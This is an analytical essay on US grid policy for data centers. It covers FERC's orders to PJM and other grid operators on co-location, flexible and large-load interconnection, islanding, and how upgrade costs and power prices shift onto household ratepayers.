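FERC returned to the issue in a separate case and found PJM's rules on co-location unreasonable because they were unclear and inconsistent. It also found PJM's existing rules on behind-the-meter generation out of date. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write terms for plants that serve co-located data centers and to offer four kinds of transmission service:

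- **Network service** is the standard option, in which PJM plans the grid to serve the customer's full demand.
- **Interim service** lets a customer that has asked for network service connect before the necessary upgrades are finished, but PJM can interrupt its supply.
- **Firm contract demand** reserves a fixed amount of grid power for a data center that gets the rest from its own plant.
- **Non-firm contract demand** also sets a fixed amount, but PJM can interrupt it.

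For example, a 500 MW data center with 400 MW of supply from the plant next door might reserve only 100 MW from the grid. If the plant failed, the data center would have to cut its use or start its own backup generators. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that the new services let such customers pay according to what they draw from the grid. This partly settles the dispute over Susquehanna's unpaid charges, though FERC left the exact rates and terms of the contract-demand services to further proceedings.

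Like the CSIS proposal, the order allows co-location under federal supervision. But FERC chose general rules instead of the proposal's case-by-case approval by the Department of Energy, and the requirements it announced include no duty to build replacement generation. Clear prices for using the grid are useful, but they don't replace a reactor's capacity. FERC also asked PJM for a report on reliability and on efforts to add power plants faster.

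PJM later tried to link large loads to new supply. When supplies ran short, its plan would have cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A replacement condition set by the Department of Energy might face similar objections, and the CSIS team does not say which law would authorize it.

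PJM also plans to buy backstop supplies outside its usual auction. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads. If those lower forecasts are right, the region needs much less replacement capacity than it seemed to need a few months earlier.

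### The case for islanding

A nuclear plant needs a grid connection to operate, so Amazon could not have solved the dispute by disconnecting Susquehanna from the grid. Running a plant off the grid, or islanding, is mainly an option for new plants, usually gas. Majkut and colleagues favor private grids of a gigawatt or more, because these would attract private investment and bring power to data centers sooner. They argue that such grids pose "no financial risk to ratepayers" and no risk to the reliability of the public grid, because other customers would not pay for upgrades and a failure on the private grid could not spread.

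The team wants the federal government to make clear that FERC does not oversee private grids that serve only a commercial arrangement between businesses. It also wants states to legalize these grids and have their utility commissions supervise them lightly. State law matters because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, states historically gave one utility the sole right to sell electricity in each area. A separate company that sells power to a data center could violate that monopoly even if it never used the utility's lines.

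Hertz-Shargel and Seiple are much less optimistic about the engineering. AI computers can change their power use almost instantly, and the swings can damage gas turbines and engines. Batteries can absorb them but may wear out quickly, and the very fast systems needed are not yet in wide commercial use. Irregular power use can also overheat equipment. Most of this analysis concerns co-located plants that keep a grid connection. The swings would probably be harder to manage without one, because fewer machines would share them.

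A data center with no grid connection also has to provide its own spare generation, which many customers share on a public grid. Data center contracts often guarantee less than an hour of downtime per year. A 1 GW site using 250 MW turbines would need four of them running, and perhaps two more in case one broke down while another was under repair. The site would then have 1.5 GW of turbines to meet 1 GW of demand, plus batteries and possibly a second gas pipeline.

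Hertz-Shargel and Seiple expect the largest technology companies to make some co-located projects work, but at considerable cost, and they doubt that the model can spread widely. They don't estimate the premium for a private grid. Power is a small part of an AI data center's total cost, so a rich company might still pay the premium to avoid a long wait, but frequent outages would be a much bigger problem than the added cost.

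Developers are nevertheless planning many such plants. *Large Load Reform* (2026), a review of grid operators by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that companies will build more than 40 GW of data centers to use behind-the-meter power. It also cites the research firm Halcyon, which has identified 28 GW of behind-the-meter gas plants in development for data centers. Neither figure is a forecast of islanding, because a behind-the-meter plant can serve a site that also uses the grid. The review cautions that many of the gas plants may never be finished and that others will seek a grid connection later. A private grid's owner who did so would face the studies, upgrades and cost disputes that the owner had avoided.

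The gas plants also weaken the claim that ratepayers face no financial risk. Islanding protects other customers from paying for a data center's wires, but they could still pay more for turbines and gas. The United States added only about 4 GW of gas capacity per year from 2023 to 2025, so building 28 GW at that pace would take seven years. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple estimate that the country will need 13 to 16 GW per year through 2035 to meet growing demand. Turbine makers already have long backlogs, and a turbine that goes to a private site is unavailable to a utility. Not all of this competition comes from islanding, because the same data center would need grid power if it didn't build its own. But the extra spare capacity does add to it, and a utility could meet part of the demand with solar and batteries instead of gas. More gas use can also raise fuel prices, which the joint report itself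 expects to feed into electricity bills.

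## Flexible connections and who pays: the 2026 federal orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads, such as data centers, to the grid. He defined large loads as those of 20 MW or more. According to the law firm White & Case, he wanted the rules to have large loads studied together with new power plants, standardize the deposits for those studies, and charge each large load the full cost of the network upgrades it required. Wright also asserted that FERC has authority over large loads that connect directly to interstate transmission lines, an area that states have traditionally supervised.

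FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments but did not adopt a national rule. On June 18, 2026, it sent "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Such an order requires an operator to defend its rules or explain how it would change them. In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commission told PJM that its tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms of service, "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory." Each operator had to address five subjects:

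- faster studies of large loads, including alternatives to conventional grid upgrades
- clear transmission costs and protection against cost-shifting
- co-location and behind-the-meter generation
- new transmission services for flexible loads
- a process for studying power plants that serve large loads nearby or on the same site

FERC suggested to PJM a threshold of 50 MW at a single site but let each operator set its own definition. A 30 MW data center would have fallen under Wright's proposal but may fall outside the new rules. According to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash." Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the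 operators failed to act.

### The operators' replies

The operators had 60 days to answer, until August 17. They could also request a pause of up to 90 days to prepare their own reforms, according to a timetable from NASUCA (2026), the national association of state consumer advocates. PJM requested a pause on July 28 (PJM, 2026). PJM and other operators filed their plans on November 16. By November 19, five operators had submitted reforms, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

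PJM proposed the largest change to the study process. It would study power plants and large loads together and cut the expected time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Developers would have to show earlier that they have money and a serious project. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators concentrated on flexible loads, clearer costs and rules for customers that bring their own generation.

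John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association objects to PJM's plan, arguing that the combined queue would slow down both power plants and their customers (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). That could happen if speculative data centers dropped out and forced PJM to restudy the plants grouped with them, as withdrawals have done in the generator queue. The earlier financial requirements should reduce that risk. Even if the plan works, it saves only a year of studies, while a major high-voltage upgrade in Northern Virginia can take 7 to 10 years. Other parties have 30 days to comment on the replies, so FERC is unlikely to rule on the November plans before mid-December.

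The orders don't cover two regions that are attracting many data centers. Texas's main grid lies almost entirely within the state and largely outside FERC's authority. Much of the Southeast has no regional grid operator. FERC could write a later rule for such areas, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). For now, southeastern utilities and state commissions will largely set their own terms.

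Texas has already passed its own law. State officials can cut power to data centers under defined conditions, and developers pay nonrefundable connection fees of about $50,000 per megawatt, according to *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States*, a summary of expert roundtables at Columbia University (Rivera Rivota, Arent and Sandalow, 2026). A 500 MW request therefore costs $25 million, which should discourage developers from filing the same project in several places.

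### The CSIS scorecard

In July 2026, Majkut and three CSIS research interns compared the six operators' existing rules with FERC's five subjects. They judged the rules "plausibly sufficient" in only 6 of the 30 cases and expected no operator to pass clearly on all five subjects. They predicted years of piecemeal reform. The plans filed in November differ from one another, which fits that forecast so far.

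The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, did better than the other operators. FERC approved its fast-track process for large loads in January 2026 and its conditional service for them in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). SPP also has a separate process for studying power plants near those loads. Majkut and colleagues take this as evidence that operators can meet FERC's goals under existing law. The operators did worst on cost-shifting, where only SPP and PJM might meet FERC's standard.

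The scorecard covers written rules and doesn't measure how long customers wait or how many megawatts an operator connects. SPP's rules were only months old when the team scored them. An operator could also do well in all five categories and still lack enough power plants, because FERC asked about future supply in a separate report. The six operators serve nearly two-thirds of U.S. electricity demand, so the scores exclude the rest, including most of Texas.

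### How a flexible connection works

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a new data center. The utility finds that the local grid can supply that much for most of the year, but until a new line is finished, it can supply only 300 MW on the worst summer afternoons. Under ordinary firm service, the developer waits for the line. Under flexible service, the data center connects now and agrees to cut its grid use by 200 MW when the operator calls for it. During those hours it can run batteries or generators, move work to another site, or pause some computing. Once the line is finished, the customer can switch to firm service if the rules allow it, or keep flexible service in return for a lower charge.

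SPP offers flexible, conditional service to large loads generally. PJM's approved flexible services are narrower. They come from FERC's December 2025 order and apply to data centers co-located with power plants. Whichever service they choose, these data centers must pay for some services that keep the grid stable or restart it after a blackout, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

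PJM has struggled to extend flexible service to other data centers. Howland reports that the plan FERC mostly rejected in October 2026 included an interim service as well as the cuts for large loads without matching generation. A service that customers choose in return for an earlier connection may avoid some of FERC's objections to those cuts. PJM included new services for large loads in its November plan, but for now SPP offers a clearer flexible option to data centers without their own power plants.

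### How much load the grid could absorb

CSIS's March 2025 report focused on new plants, lines and permits, with little about flexibility. That same month, Duke University researcher Tyler Norris told a House subcommittee that the existing grid could take on a lot of new demand if new customers accepted brief cuts in power from the grid. *Congressional Testimony of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University* (Norris, 2025) draws on a study of 22 grid areas that serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand. The grid has room because its builders sized it for extreme weather, and on average it runs at only 53 percent of its peak.

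Norris and colleagues estimated how much new load could connect before total demand exceeded what each area was already prepared to serve:

| Share of the new load's yearly power use cut | Equivalent time at full shutdown | New load the grid could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW |

The average cut would last about two hours. In nearly 90 percent of the affected hours, the new loads could keep at least half their power. Because most cuts would be partial, they would be spread over more hours than the table suggests.

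The estimate is consistent with the CSIS team's claim about spare capacity, which concerned peak demand. In theory, the exchange looks attractive to a developer. Waiting two years means losing about 17,500 hours of operation, while the middle rate means losing the equivalent of 44 hours a year.

Norris called the result a "first-order estimate" and said the country would still need new plants and lines. The study compares total demand with total capacity in each area, so it can't show whether the lines into Ashburn have spare capacity. It found room for about 18 GW in PJM at the 0.5 percent rate, while PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Even if every new data center agreed to those cuts, PJM would need other ways to serve about 12 GW.

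Developers may also refuse flexible connections. Participants in the Columbia roundtables said most of the largest technology companies had resisted firm commitments to cut their power use. Many want power 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. Majkut and colleagues write that many data centers can "modulate their load at will." Pilot projects in Arizona, North Carolina and France have shown that data centers can adjust their use. Some AI training can wait, but a data center that answers users in real time is less flexible and would probably need on-site generation or batteries.

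### How costs shift to other customers

Flexible service can reduce or postpone upgrades, but somebody still has to pay for the ones that remain. In a hypothetical example, a utility spends $60 million a year on its grid and collects it from 400,000 households, or $150 each. A data center arrives that will use 20 percent of the system, and it needs an upgrade costing $12 million a year. If the utility divides all its costs by use, the result depends on what happens next:

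| Hypothetical case | Yearly grid cost | Data center pays | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $60 million | None | $150 |
| Data center opens as planned | $72 million | $14.4 million | $144 |
| Upgrade costs twice as much | $84 million | $16.8 million | $168 |
| Utility builds the $12 million upgrade, but the data center never opens | $72 million | None | $180 |

In the second row, households save money even though they help pay for the data center's upgrade, because the data center also helps pay for the existing grid. They lose money if the upgrade is expensive enough or the project fails. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) report mixed evidence in a Columbia literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. One study of four states found that large data centers either had no effect on other customers'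 rates or paid more than their own cost of service. Another found that customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers.

The review also describes less visible ways for costs to shift. A utility may classify a major line as benefiting the whole system, even if a data center created the need for it. It may also give a large customer a discount in a confidential contract, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the customer is covering its costs.

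### Large-load tariffs and federal money

Majkut's work supports two remedies. The first is a large-load tariff, which sets separate rates and terms for very large customers. It can include minimum payments, deposits and fees that the customer owes even if it uses less power than planned. In the hypothetical case of the data center that never opens, a binding contract for the full $12 million would keep each household at $150 instead of $180, if the developer could pay. Oregon already requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries, and many other states are considering similar measures.

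FERC asked PJM for a standard agreement under which large loads would repay upgrade costs. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the commission still had not settled who pays for network upgrades (Howland (2026), *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department has urged continuous tracking of whether projects open, shrink or get canceled, to help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would help regulators catch failed projects sooner, but making the developer pay would require a contract.

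Tariffs have limits too. It is often hard to prove that only one data center benefits from an upgrade. And a tariff for wires doesn't stop a data center from raising the price everyone pays in PJM's capacity auction.

The second remedy is federal money for shared grid investment, such as the grants CSIS wanted to direct to high-voltage equipment. If a grant covered half of the hypothetical $12 million upgrade, each household would pay $132 instead of $144. But the other $6 million a year would come from taxpayers, including people who live far from the data center. Federal income taxes fall more heavily on people with high incomes than electricity bills do, and some lines benefit many states. But if an upgrade mainly serves one data center, a grant would help a company that can usually afford the cost and would weaken its incentive to choose a cheaper site.

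It would be sensible to make data centers pay for the upgrades they cause and save federal money for lines with wide benefits. The federal grid fund couldn't cover much anyway. CSIS counted $2.4 billion left in it, little more than half of the transmission charges reported for the seven PJM states in 2024.

### Whether data centers raise power prices

Majkut and colleagues write that wholesale power prices have risen "as much as 267 percent" around data centers, without giving the period in the text. The figure appears to come from a 2025 Bloomberg News analysis that compared prices with those five years earlier. The pandemic had made power unusually cheap in 2020, so the comparison starts from a low base. An increase of 267 percent would turn a price of $20 per megawatt-hour into about $73. But "as much as" describes the most extreme location, and households also pay for local wires and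 other costs that wholesale prices don't include.

The increase over time also includes changes in fuel costs and everything else that affects the market. The Columbia literature review cites a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of data centers. In it, being near data centers was associated with local wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher than in places more than 150 miles away. Developers don't choose sites at random, so this difference may also have other causes.

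Between 2019 and 2024, however, retail electricity prices generally rose less in states where demand grew faster, because those states spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Elsewhere, much of the increase came from spending on local wires, storm damage, wildfire prevention and natural gas. The Columbia roundtable summary concludes that large loads had not been a main cause of higher prices. That conclusion is worth checking against other evidence, because Google's charitable arm helped fund both Columbia papers and Google buys a lot of power for data centers. The conclusion also mostly describes the past, and in 2025 residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation.

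PJM is the clearest exception. Its independent market monitor blamed current and planned data centers for a 56 percent rise in total wholesale power costs in 2025, to $80.5 billion, according to an E&E News article reposted in Climate Power's *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*. That implies an increase of about $29 billion. PJM's capacity price also rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. Participants in the Columbia roundtables agreed that expected data centers had helped raise capacity prices, but some thought the demand forecasts were two or three times too high, in which case customers could be paying for data centers that are never built.

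The evidence supports Majkut's concern about cost-shifting, especially in PJM, but the 267 percent figure is a poor measure of it. A household's bill depends on the cost of new supply and how its state divides that cost among customers.

Majkut and colleagues stress that FERC's authority does not cover that second decision. FERC can make operators publish transmission costs and protect one transmission customer, usually a utility, from paying another's share. State commissions then decide how to split the utility's bill between the data center and households. Even if all six operators satisfied FERC, a state could let its utilities charge households for upgrades made for a data center.
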